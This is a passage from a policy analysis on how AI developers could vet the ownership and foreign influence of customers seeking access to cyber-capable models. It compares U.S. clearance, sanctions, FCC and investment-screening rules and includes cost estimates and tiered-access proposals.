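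These people approve an application, whereas a cleared company's officers have continuing duties. A developer could require one senior person at the company to answer questions about how it uses its access and confirm every year that the user list is correct. That person would also have the power to suspend the company's access. At the testing firm this would probably be the founder. It would also be sensible to make the firm report the officer's departure, since an owner who wanted the model's output might start by replacing the person who refused to provide it.

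**Excluding the parent company** matters more for AI customers than almost anything else in the clearance model, and the existing terms only partly achieve it. Both developers limit who may use the model, and Anthropic's approval for one organisation doesn't extend to its affiliates. These rules should keep an employee of the British parent from logging in. They are less clear about whether the testing firm's directors can ask for a list of unpatched flaws and pass it to the parent in London.

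A contract could close that gap by restricting exploits and details of unpatched flaws to the named team and the client concerned. It could also forbid the parent from managing the team's laptops or email. The electronic communications plan in a mitigation agreement is the model for this, and a developer could ask a firm with forty employees for a one-page version.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* similarly recommends that AI developers adapt an existing safeguard, the technology control plan, for their own staff. Companies have used these plans for decades to control foreign employees' access to restricted technology. Other industries record who opened a file, but a model can generate sensitive information on demand, so the article recommends logging what employees ask and what the model produces. Developers could log customers' use in the same way, but the logs wouldn't show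 what happens to an answer after someone copies it.

**Approved outside directors** would carry over worst. A contract could require the testing firm to appoint directors whom Anthropic approves, but if the firm also used OpenAI's models, OpenAI might want different people. Directors approved by one supplier would also see the firm's confidential dealings with that supplier's competitors. Few companies would accept such an intrusion just to use a software product.

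The directors would also be a slow remedy. They meet a few times a year and can stop an owner from replacing the chief executive or closing a department, but an employee can copy an exploit in seconds. For foreign influence that doesn't come from shares, the operating manual on eCFR includes other measures, such as separating the part of the company that does the sensitive work or setting up a special committee of executives. A developer could adopt those measures without changing the board.

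**Change reports** need some adjustment. A cleared company must tell DCSA when it begins talks that could lead to foreign control. Buyers and sellers usually promise to keep such talks secret, and they might not trust an AI developer with the news, especially if it also sold services to a rival bidder. A developer can wait longer than DCSA because it can pause access on the day a sale closes. It could require the customer to give notice by that day, then suspend the most dangerous functions until it had reviewed the new owner, while letting the customer's ordinary defensive work continue.

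Developers can carry out **periodic inspection** more often than DCSA, but they see less of the company. DCSA may visit once every 12 or 18 months, if it keeps to schedule. A developer can examine the company's use of the model every day, and Anthropic by default requires human reviewers to look at activity that its software flags. But DCSA can open cupboards and question employees, while a developer's usage logs can't show whether someone is photographing the screen or whether the employer ran the background checks it promised.

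A developer could reserve the right to audit customers in its contracts and hire a security firm to visit a few of them at random. The developer could also copy the clearance system's annual self-inspection, though some DCSA field staff suspected companies of filling in the paperwork without doing the checks.

**Revocation** works better for AI than for secrets. Both developers can withdraw access quickly, and OpenAI can instead make continued access depend on new conditions. Either could also require a departing customer to delete its stored exploits, as a contractor must return classified material, but neither could easily verify the deletion.

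The clearance system is fairer because a company can appeal a finding that it is under foreign influence. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, preferably with better evidence, but a new application isn't an appeal. If the testing firm were rejected because of a mistaken belief about its owner, it might keep sending irrelevant certificates.

### Who should do the vetting?

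A developer can copy most of these rules into a contract, but it doesn't have the government's powers. DCSA can consult intelligence reports about an owner, inspect the company's premises and stop it from winning classified contracts. Lying to DCSA is a crime. A developer can rely only on public records, whatever the applicant sends it, and the threat of withdrawing the model. That threat is weaker if the customer can switch to a competitor's model or download an open one.

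The developer is still the natural reviewer for most applications. It sees how each customer uses the model, knows which functions are dangerous, and can act immediately. But it earns money from the customers it approves, which gives it a reason to be lenient. It also sees only its own applicants. If Anthropic rejected the testing firm because of a hidden investor, the firm could then apply to OpenAI, which might never hear about the investor.

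A shared independent body could solve that problem by checking a company once and sending the result to every developer, much as the government's five security agencies generally accept one another's clearances. The testing firm would fill in one form and report a new owner to one place. Developers could still decide for themselves what each customer may do.

Several groups want common rules, although they don't propose this exact body. Aspen Digital calls for a public framework for early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, starting with who is eligible. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, asks who sets the levels of access, on what published criteria, and what rejected applicants can do about it. RUSI also thinks a shared standard would help developers resist political pressure, because each now has to negotiate with governments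 alone.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* describes a taskforce, run by RUSI, of AI developers, outside evaluators and security experts. The taskforce covers access for people who test models for safety, so it is only a partial precedent, but it does suggest that competitors can discuss access rules together.

A shared vetting body would bring new risks. If it approved a bad customer by mistake, that customer could gain access to every developer's model, and an honest firm could be shut out of the whole market by one wrongful rejection. Foreign intelligence services would want its files, which would show who can use the most dangerous tools and who owns those companies. If developers paid for the body, it might come under pressure to approve their customers. Without government help, it would know no more about secret owners than a good commercial investigator.

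Only the government can supply that intelligence, and it has already begun to influence who gets access. In June the president signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that created a voluntary process for developers to work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access to the most capable models. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

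Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the legal basis as uncertain. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that export controls did not cover remote use of cloud software if the customer received no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have had it. One of Anthropic's customers sued. Officials could therefore force a developer to exclude customers, at least for a while, but a court might later rule that they had exceeded their powers.

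The rules for trusted partners are much less open than those for clearances. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the framework called for detailed logs of who used the models and for reviews by officials from various parts of the administration. The White House didn't plan to publish it, and it was unclear who qualified as a trusted partner or whether foreign governments could. By September, companies were competing for a place without understanding the process, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

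Adam Conner argued against this secrecy in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Without public rules, he wrote, officials could give early access to one political party's national committee and deny it to the other. The example is hypothetical and comes from a left-leaning think tank, and Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model. But a secret list would make favouritism hard to detect under any president. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its GPT-5.6 launch but said it didn't believe this kind of process should become the long-term default.

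DCSA's process can be slow and unpredictable, but it compares well here because a company can read the form, the eight factors and the text of a standard proxy agreement before it applies. If officials help choose AI customers, those published procedures may be more worth copying than the special boards.

DCSA's limited capacity is another reason to keep the government's role small. The agency already faces a possible twentyfold increase in ownership reviews, and Covington wrote that it remained to be seen how the agency would manage them. If DCSA also had to review every AI customer, defenders would wait behind defence contractors.

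The best arrangement would probably divide the work. The developer would judge the customer's security work and monitor its use of the model. A shared body would check ownership and receive reports of changes. For the few customers that want the most dangerous access, the government would say only whether it knows of a serious reason for concern about the company or its owners. Just Security suggests something similar for vetting developers' employees, in which sensitive intelligence would stay with the government and the developer would receive only a recommendation. The arrangement could start with Anthropic's highest level of access, which Anthropic reviews together with the government.

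An applicant could find it very hard to challenge a recommendation based on secret evidence. The government should at least have to meet a deadline and let the company ask another official to review the case. Otherwise, a mistaken intelligence report could ruin a small testing firm that never learned what was in it.

### The testing firm at 12 and 70 per cent

The testing firm shows how differently the two systems treat the same owner. For simplicity, suppose the founder has bought out the Cayman fund, leaving the British security company as the only other shareholder. In the first case the British company owns 12 per cent and appoints one director, and in the second it owns 70 per cent.

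The clearance-style review below uses DCSA's ownership rules but doesn't require a sponsor or any classified work. The AI rules are those for penetration testing.

| | Clearance-style review | Current AI access rules |
|---|---|---|
| Likely outcome at 12 per cent | Approval under a security control agreement | Approval if the evidence about the firm's work is good |
| Likely outcome at 70 per cent | Approval under a special security agreement | The same |
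| Delay | DCSA's target is 120 days | Anthropic aims for two weeks but is running late, and client work takes about another week; OpenAI publishes no target |
| Burden at 12 per cent | The SF 328, clearances for the required officials, at least one outside director, a security committee and yearly reports | Business and identity checks, proof of testing work and promises about security |
| Burden at 70 per cent | All of that, but with at least three outside directors, stricter limits on the owner's role and perhaps shared-services and office-location plans | The same as at 12 per cent |

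The clearance-style review seems excessive for a 12 per cent stake. The founder controls the firm and can refuse any improper request, so a paid outside director would add little. The firm would also wait months for permission to use a tool that its competitors already had.

The AI rules seem too relaxed for a 70 per cent stake. The British company could replace the founder, decide who manages the laptops and ask for whatever the testers found, including the raw output that Anthropic keeps from clients. The developer would have no reason to notice any of this, since it might never have heard about the purchase.

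In both cases a British executive sits on the board and may hear about the firm's discoveries at meetings, a risk that hardly changes with the ownership percentage. A rule that applied only above 50 per cent would miss this risk in the lower case. A contract that kept unpatched flaws out of board papers would address it in both, and would cost the firm almost nothing.

A British buyer is also an easy case. If the buyer were Chinese and owned 70 per cent of the firm, Anthropic's ban would exclude the firm regardless of how careful its staff were or what protections it offered. A 12 per cent Chinese stake might not trigger the ban unless it came with other powers. In both cases, DCSA would weigh the owner's country, rights and record, and could in principle accept protective measures. Anthropic's rule is quicker and easier to understand, but it can only allow or exclude a firm.

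### Would it exclude defenders abroad?

The Code of Federal Regulations limits facility clearances to companies that exist under American law and operate in the United States. Applied to AI, that condition would shut out foreign hospitals, banks and software companies, including some of the partners Anthropic has already chosen. It would also hurt American users, because they run software that people in other countries maintain.

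Foreign governments have noticed the danger. According to RUSI, the June restrictions showed that the United States could cut off users in allied countries from a frontier model overnight. RUSI expects such restrictions to encourage other countries to build their own models or rely on open ones, including China's. A rule meant to keep dangerous tools under American supervision could therefore push users toward tools that Americans can't supervise.

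An AI developer can drop the nationality condition and keep the rest of the model. The condition makes sense for classified information, which belongs to the American government, but much less sense for a commercial service. A developer could ask a German company who owns it, who is responsible for its access and whether its parent can see the results, just as it would ask an American one.

American rules already allow some reliance on other governments. In exceptional cases, the operating manual lets some senior officials of a foreign-owned company be citizens of the owner's country, if that country has given the United States security assurances about them. According to Just Security, the rules on arms exports don't bar access on nationality alone. A company can rely on a clearance from the host government, or screen employees for ties to certain countries. Mayer Brown reports that the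 Commerce Department's second letter to Anthropic, in June, exempted certain trusted partners together with their foreign employees, so approving the organisation replaced checking each employee's nationality separately.

Allied governments could similarly vouch for their own companies' ownership. This wouldn't help a defender whose government refuses to take part or is the main threat. A human rights group in exile, for instance, can't rely on the state that hacks it to vouch for it. Developers would have to assess such applicants themselves.

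### Could small firms afford it?

A testing firm with forty employees would struggle to pay for three outside directors, a security committee and separate email servers. The R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that "the little guy tends to lose" under any system of selective access, whether a company or a regulator chooses who gets in. R Street generally favours free markets, so one would expect it to dislike such restrictions. But the history of the clearance system gives its argument some support, since small contractors already struggle with much of the paperwork.

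By contrast, the president's June order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. These organisations have few security staff and would be among the first to abandon a long ownership form.

Most AI customers don't need the riskiest functions, so a developer could exempt them from the heavier checks. They could also buy test results from someone else. *Asymmetry by Design* describes a scheme in which the operator of a very powerful system, perhaps a government, keeps tight control of it and carries out test attacks for other organisations. A hospital, for example, would get a list of weaknesses to fix without anyone vetting its board.

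That is a good answer for the hospital but a bad one for the small testing firm, which would lose its clients to large companies if it couldn't afford direct access and they could. Dropping the special boards would remove much of the problem. A developer could reduce the rest by accepting one ownership file for every product and letting firms with simple, domestic ownership finish quickly. A small firm with complicated investors would still face more work than its competitors. This would be hard to avoid entirely, because the reviewer needs to understand complicated ownership.

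### Does ownership predict misuse?

American ownership doesn't make a company safe, as the Harold Martin case showed. A criminal gang could also register a company in Delaware with American shareholders.

Attackers may not need privileged access either. RUSI cites a case Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets by building its own software around a commercially available model. R Street goes further and argues that selective access isn't stopping attackers from getting capable models, but is keeping the tools from defenders who weren't chosen. If that is right, an ownership check would block only one of several ways for attackers to get capable models.

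The objection is strong against any system that treats ownership as a measure of trustworthiness, but weaker against a check that only establishes who is entitled to give the testers orders. Safeguards on ordinary models, account security and monitoring can all reduce misuse by criminals and employees, but none of them reveals that this person has changed. An attacker who can already get a good model elsewhere has less reason to buy a testing firm, but the firm also has clients who have invited it into their networks, which a model alone can't provide.

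A developer that can afford only one improvement should probably spend the money on detecting misuse and stolen accounts, since these can occur at any customer. Reviewing ownership would come next, and only for customers whose access is dangerous enough to justify it. A firm with American owners should get the same monitoring as one with British owners, because knowing who owns a firm doesn't show what its testers will do.

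## Would a lighter ownership check do the job for less?

An AI developer could learn a lot about who owns its customers without copying DCSA's whole process. American agencies have designed four cheaper ownership checks for other purposes. The Treasury's sanctions rule is well established, but the other three are suspended, new or still being tested.

### The 50 per cent rules

The Treasury publishes lists of sanctioned people and companies, which it calls blocked persons. Americans must freeze blocked persons' property and may not do business with them. A company also counts as blocked if blocked persons together own 50 per cent or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if it is not listed itself. For example, a company is blocked if three sanctioned investors each own 20 per cent of it.

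Each business screens its own customers, usually with commercial software. The Treasury doesn't check customers in advance, but it can fine a business even for an honest mistake. Screening is cheap when ownership is simple, because a clerk only has to type in the names of the customer and its owners, though the clerk has to know those names first.

The rule is based only on share ownership, not on other kinds of control. It no longer applies once a sanctioned investor cuts a stake from 51 to 49 per cent, even if the investor keeps the right to choose the chief executive. The rule also depends on sanctions lists, and most foreign companies aren't on one, whatever their intentions.

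In September 2025 the Commerce Department adopted a similar rule for exports. It extended the restrictions on companies on certain export blacklists to foreign companies at least 50 per cent owned by them. An exporter who learned that a blacklisted company owned part of a customer had to find out how much or apply for a licence.

About six weeks later, the department suspended the rule until 9 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to trade relations with China. An AI developer could copy the test into its contracts, but it shouldn't count on the government to enforce the rule, because enforcement depends on the trade truce.

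The department used a different test in a November rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres need a licence to provide "significant" computing power from these chips to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. A customer can answer a question about headquarters more easily than one about ownership percentages, but the answer may not reveal a powerful minority shareholder.

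### A declaration about foreign adversaries

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses broadcasters, telephone companies and undersea cables. The FCC's *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control* (2026) will require many licence holders to declare whether a foreign adversary controls them. The adversaries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro.

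A company must answer "yes" if there is a stake of at least 10 per cent in its votes or equity, or a power to decide important matters through a board seat, a contract or an informal arrangement. A company that considers its 10 per cent shareholder powerless must still answer "yes" and then prove it. A company that isn't sure must also answer "yes", so one whose venture fund refuses to name its investors can't simply answer "no".

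During the consultation, a technology trade group wanted a 50 per cent threshold and a think tank wanted 5 per cent. The cybersecurity company SentinelOne asked the FCC to include commercial dependence, such as reliance on an important contract. The FCC refused because it thought every major global company was subject to some influence from China's government. Its test therefore doesn't cover a firm's reliance on a foreign client for most of its revenue, which DCSA would consider.

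The test also catches some people who may be harmless. A Chinese citizen on a work visa who owns 10 per cent of a start-up would trigger a "yes", while one with permanent residence would not. Employing Chinese citizens doesn't trigger a "yes".

The FCC decided not to verify answers as they arrive, but it will investigate suspicious ones later. It plans to publish most of the filings so that outsiders can raise concerns, and it can revoke the licence of a company that lies. This approach works best against companies with a valuable licence to lose, and less well against a shell company that needs access for only a week.

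The FCC estimates that each company will need two hours of a paralegal's time, at a cost of $116. PolicyRisk's *FCC Seeks Foreign Control Data From 18,000 Firms* (2026), a summary of the FCC's June paperwork notice, lists about 18,000 respondents and 36,000 hours in total, or about $2.1 million at the FCC's hourly rate.

The National Association of Broadcasters replied that the work was more complicated, would take longer and needed lawyers. The FCC answered that even an hour's disruption of the digital economy would probably cost billions of dollars. By its own figures, an hour of that economy's output was worth $540 million, and it didn't estimate how likely the declarations are to prevent any disruption. The low cost is a better argument for the rule than the FCC's calculation of the benefits.

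Nobody has yet shown that two hours is realistic. The rule took effect on 9 June, but licence holders don't have to file until the FCC announces a date. In April the law firm Wiley described the filing requirement as delayed indefinitely (*FCC Foreign Adversary Control Order Takes Effect June 9*). The FCC was still taking comments on the paperwork in August.

### Checking the investor in advance

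The Treasury's Known Investor Program would examine investors before they propose a deal to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. An investor that files often could provide background information once, and officials could use it to review later deals faster.

The Treasury tried this with some of its most frequent filers and published draft rules for comment in the Federal Register (2026). An investor would be ineligible if any of these were true:

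- Its headquarters, or its parent's, are in an adversary country.
- An adversary government, or a company on one of six American blacklists, owns more than 10 per cent of it or can appoint a director.
- A company or citizen from an adversary country owns more than 25 per cent of it.
- Any of its directors or officers is a citizen of an adversary country or mainly works there.
- It has filed fewer than three deals with the committee in the past three years.

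These are only some of the 15 draft tests. Investors would apply the tests to themselves and certify their answers. Those who qualify would complete a long questionnaire about everyone with a stake of more than 5 per cent, their limited partners and their links to governments. They would also explain how their representatives on company boards share what they learn with colleagues. That question would be especially useful to an AI developer, because a fund's representative might hear about unpatched flaws at a board meeting.

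The Treasury hasn't estimated how long the questionnaire takes to complete and has asked investors which parts would be hardest. Taking part wouldn't guarantee approval of any deal, and it might not save much time, because the committee already approves about 70 per cent of deals in its first 30 or 45 days. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* that an official expected the full programme to start in 2027.

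The requirement for three recent deals would exclude small and new investors, but an AI developer could drop it and still let investors file their information once for reuse. A venture fund with stakes in thirty security start-ups could give a reviewer one confidential file, and each start-up could refer to that file when it applied. The start-ups would never see the names of the fund's investors, so the fund would have less reason to refuse to disclose them. The reviewer would still need to know what rights the fund has in each start-up, and an investor that passed last year might have new backers.

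### What company registers can confirm

A developer could check a customer's answers against official company registers, though these vary a lot between countries. Most show that a company exists, when it registered and who its directors are, but fewer show who ultimately owns it.

Britain has one of the more useful registers, which the public can search for free. Companies must name anyone with more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, or with certain other forms of control. In November 2025 Britain began requiring identity checks for directors and these major owners. The checks can confirm that a named owner is a real person, but they can't rule out that the person is holding the shares for someone else.

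Singapore's register shows a private company's direct shareholders, but the separate register of ultimate controllers is closed to the public. In the European Union, a 2022 court ruling struck down the rule that gave everyone access to owner registers, and several countries then closed theirs.

The United States gives outsiders very little information about who owns a company. A 2021 law required many small companies to tell the Treasury who owned at least 25 per cent of them or had substantial control over them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business there still have to report, and they can leave out American owners.

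This change made less difference to AI developers than it might seem, because the database was never open to the public. The law also exempted companies with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, an office there and over $5 million in annual sales, so a testing firm with forty employees might never have had to report. To check who owns a private Delaware company, a developer mostly has to rely on the company's own documents.

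No public register reliably shows side letters, loan conditions or an investor's right to attend board meetings. A register can expose a false statement about shares, but a clean entry doesn't prove that nobody else has power over the company.

### One owner, several answers

These tests can give different answers about the same company. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 45 per cent of an American security firm and appoints one of the firm's directors.

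| Test | How it treats the chain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple multiplication | 60 per cent of 45 per cent | The Chinese company has a 27 per cent economic share |
| Treasury sanctions rule, if the Chinese company were sanctioned | The Singapore company counts as blocked, and it owns 45 per cent | The American firm is not blocked |
| FCC test | 27 per cent of the equity and 45 per cent of the votes | The firm must answer "yes" |
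| Known Investor Program | The Singapore company's parent is in China | The Singapore company is ineligible |
| FOCI review | Officials consider the stake, the board seat and every owner up the chain | They would find foreign influence |

The FCC figures differ because control, unlike a share of the profits, doesn't shrink at each step. The Chinese company gets only 60 per cent of the Singapore company's profits, but it can decide how the Singapore company casts all its votes. So the FCC treats any voting stake of 50 per cent or more as 100 per cent when it works down a chain of owners.

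The sanctions test treats the Singapore company similarly, but that company's 45 per cent stake in the American firm is just below the 50 per cent limit, so the firm is not blocked. If another sanctioned investor bought 5 per cent of the firm, the stakes would total 50 per cent and the firm would be blocked. If the Chinese company instead cut its stake in the Singapore company from 60 to 49 per cent, and no other sanctioned investor held shares there, the Singapore company would no longer count as blocked and none of its 45 per cent would count against the American firm. Yet the Chinese company might be nearly as powerful as before.

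The Commerce Department's suspended rule has a similar limit, though it was written for foreign buyers and wouldn't cover an American firm in the United States. The headquarters test in the chip rule would probably miss the firm too, if "ultimate parent" means a majority owner.

Anthropic's ban on control from unsupported regions gives ownership above 50 per cent only as an example of control. The American firm doesn't fit that example, because neither 27 nor 45 per cent is high enough. The ban's general wording could still cover the firm, depending on who owns the other 55 per cent. If the founder owns all of that 55 per cent, the founder can outvote the Singapore company on ordinary matters. But if it is split among fifty employees and only 80 per cent of all shares are usually voted, the Singapore company's 45 per cent would be 56 per cent of the votes cast.

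Anthropic could settle such cases with a written rule, for instance that anyone who usually casts most of the votes counts as having control.

### The cost for 1,000 AI customers

No AI developer has published what ownership checks would cost. The following estimate is therefore rough, and several of its assumptions are invented.

The best available guide to the cost of a document review is a one-time survey of foreign ownership that the FCC approved in 2023. The FCC expected 1,500 international telephone companies to spend six hours each, at a total cost of $1.35 million. It put the total at 4,500 hours, although 1,500 times six is 9,000. The figures would make sense if the companies' own staff did half the work and outside lawyers did the other half at $300 an hour, since 4,500 hours at that rate cost exactly $1.35 million.

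The estimate assumes that:

- An hour of a customer's staff time costs $58, as in the FCC's new rule, and an hour of a lawyer's time costs $300.
- An hour of the developer's staff time costs $100 (invented).
- A declaration takes the customer two staff hours and the developer 15 minutes (the 15 minutes is invented).
- A document review takes the customer three staff hours and three lawyer hours, and the developer four hours (the four hours is invented).
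- Two per cent of customers, or 20 companies, need full mitigation (invented).
- Full mitigation costs each of them $350,000 in the first year: $150,000 for three outside directors, $60,000 for lawyers, $60,000 for separate networks, $50,000 for a part-time security officer and $30,000 for an audit (all invented).

| Check | Companies | Cost to each customer | Cost to the developer per customer | Total |
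|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 1,000 | $116 | $25 | $141,000 |
| Document review | 1,000 | $1,074 | $400 | $1,474,000 |
| Full mitigation | 20 | $350,000 | Not included | $7,000,000 |

Protecting 20 companies with special boards would cost nearly five times as much as reviewing the ownership documents of all 1,000. Full mitigation would still cost more in total even if the assumptions were far off. At only $100,000 per company, the 20 companies would spend $2 million. If 5 per cent of customers needed it, roughly the share of cleared facilities with an agreement in 2017, the cost at $350,000 each would be $17.5 million.

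The cost of declarations depends more on who does the work. If companies need lawyers, as the broadcasters say, two hours of a lawyer's time would raise the total from $141,000 to $625,000.

The document reviews for 1,000 such customers would take the developer 4,000 hours, or about a year's work for two full-time employees. A large AI company could afford that. With 100,000 customers, it would need more than 200 reviewers.

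These figures exclude the cost of delays and of honest companies giving up. The estimate also treats every customer as average, but a document review might take an hour for a firm with two American owners and weeks for one with several foreign funds among its owners.

### Matching the check to the access

The estimate suggests using declarations widely, document reviews for riskier customers, and special boards almost never. The FCC similarly divides licences into three groups. Holders of the most sensitive licences must answer "yes" or "no", holders in the middle group must file only if their answer is "yes", and the rest are exempt from the initial filing.

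An AI developer could base its groups on the access that a customer requests:

| Access requested | Before approval | After approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic defensive work | A one-page declaration about owners, with a document review for anyone who answers "yes" or "unsure" | A new declaration every year |
| Penetration testing and writing exploits | An ownership chart, the shareholder agreement and the names of everyone with at least 10 per cent or the right to appoint a director, checked against registers | Notice of a new owner by the day the sale closes, and a short confirmation every three months |
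| Testing power grids and other critical systems | The same, but down to 5 per cent, plus a government check for known concerns | The same, plus random audits |

The declaration should ask about any foreign government, as well as companies and citizens from adversary countries. A list like the FCC's would miss a Gulf state's sovereign fund, for example. Individuals who apply in their own name could skip the ownership questions because they have no shareholders, but they should say whom they work for.

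At the two upper levels, the contract would also limit what owners can see and whose computers they can manage, as suggested earlier. For a company with a controlling foreign owner, these limits might cost $20,000 (an invented figure), mainly for lawyers and separate device management, compared with $350,000 for full mitigation.

The Defense Department faces a similar choice about its proposed ownership reviews for unclassified contracts. National Law Review's *Washington Tightens Scrutiny of Foreign Investment, Ownership, Control, and Influence* (2026) noted in August that it was unclear whether DCSA would use its usual mitigation measures for companies with these contracts or develop new ones. If DCSA develops lighter measures, AI developers could learn from the results.

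Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 customers want only basic access and 300 want one of the upper levels. If 10 per cent of the basic customers answer "yes" or "unsure", 370 companies would need a document review. With contract limits for 20 foreign-controlled companies, the total would be about $1.1 million:

$141,000 + (370 × $1,474) + (20 × $20,000) = $1,086,380

This is less than the cost of reviewing everyone's documents without any limits on owners. It leaves out what the government would spend on its checks.

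The design depends on basic access being much less dangerous than the higher levels. If a customer with basic access can get around the remaining safeguards and make the model write exploits, a hostile owner could do the same after filing only a one-page declaration. A developer would have to test the safeguards at the basic level at least as carefully as it reviews customers at the higher ones.

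### If the owner is hidden

The Singapore chain shows what each check could find. Suppose the American firm knows that the Singapore company owns 45 per cent of it but has never asked who owns that company. For basic access, a careful firm would answer "unsure" and get a document review, but a careless one would answer "no" and the developer would probably approve it. For penetration testing, the firm would have to name the Singapore company, and a reviewer could look it up in Singapore's register and find the Chinese shareholder the same day.

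Now suppose the Chinese company hides its stake. A businessman in Singapore appears in the register as the owner of the 60 per cent, but has privately promised to follow the Chinese company's instructions. The documents are all consistent, so the reviewer would find nothing wrong. An intelligence agency might know about the promise, but the government would run intelligence checks only on applicants for the highest level.

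DCSA could miss the promise too, but it would still limit the Singapore company's role, because the company is foreign whoever is behind it. The hidden Chinese owner would face the same outside directors and separate networks as an honest Singaporean owner. A declaration that covers only adversary countries offers no such protection when the owner acts through a company in another country.

For that reason, the contract limits should apply to every controlling shareholder, including American ones. They cost much less than a special board and don't require the developer to know who the owner really is. Neither the limits nor a document review would stop the firm's managers from secretly breaking the contract, so the developer would also need usage records, occasional audits and reports from the firm's employees.

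### If the owner changes later

Direct sales are fairly easy to handle. If the Singapore company raised its stake from 45 to 60 per cent, the firm would notify the developer on closing day, and the developer could pause exploit writing and review the new arrangement. The FCC gives its licence holders 30 days to report a change that puts them under an adversary's control. If the developer allowed that long, a new owner could collect 60 unpatched flaws before the firm had to report the sale, at the two a day assumed in the earlier example.

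A pause could hurt an honest firm that is in the middle of a client's test. The developer could avoid this by letting the firm submit the buyer's details confidentially before the sale. If the buyer already had an up-to-date investor file, the review might take only a day or two.

A sale higher up the ownership chain is harder to detect. If the Chinese company bought its 60 per cent from a Singaporean family six months after the American firm applied, the firm might report no change in good faith.

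Regular confirmations would help if the firm had to ask its major shareholders about their owners each time. With yearly confirmations, a sale on a random day would go unnoticed for six months on average, long enough to collect about 365 flaws. With quarterly confirmations, those averages would fall to about 45 days and 91 flaws. If each confirmation took ten minutes of staff time, as the Defense Department assumes for its own contractors, the 300 customers at the upper levels would together spend about $11,600 a year on quarterly confirmations.

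The firm could also use its shareholder agreement to require the Singapore company to report any new majority owner within a few days. The developer could set up its own alerts for changes in registers such as Singapore's, but it could not do the same for a holding company in Delaware.
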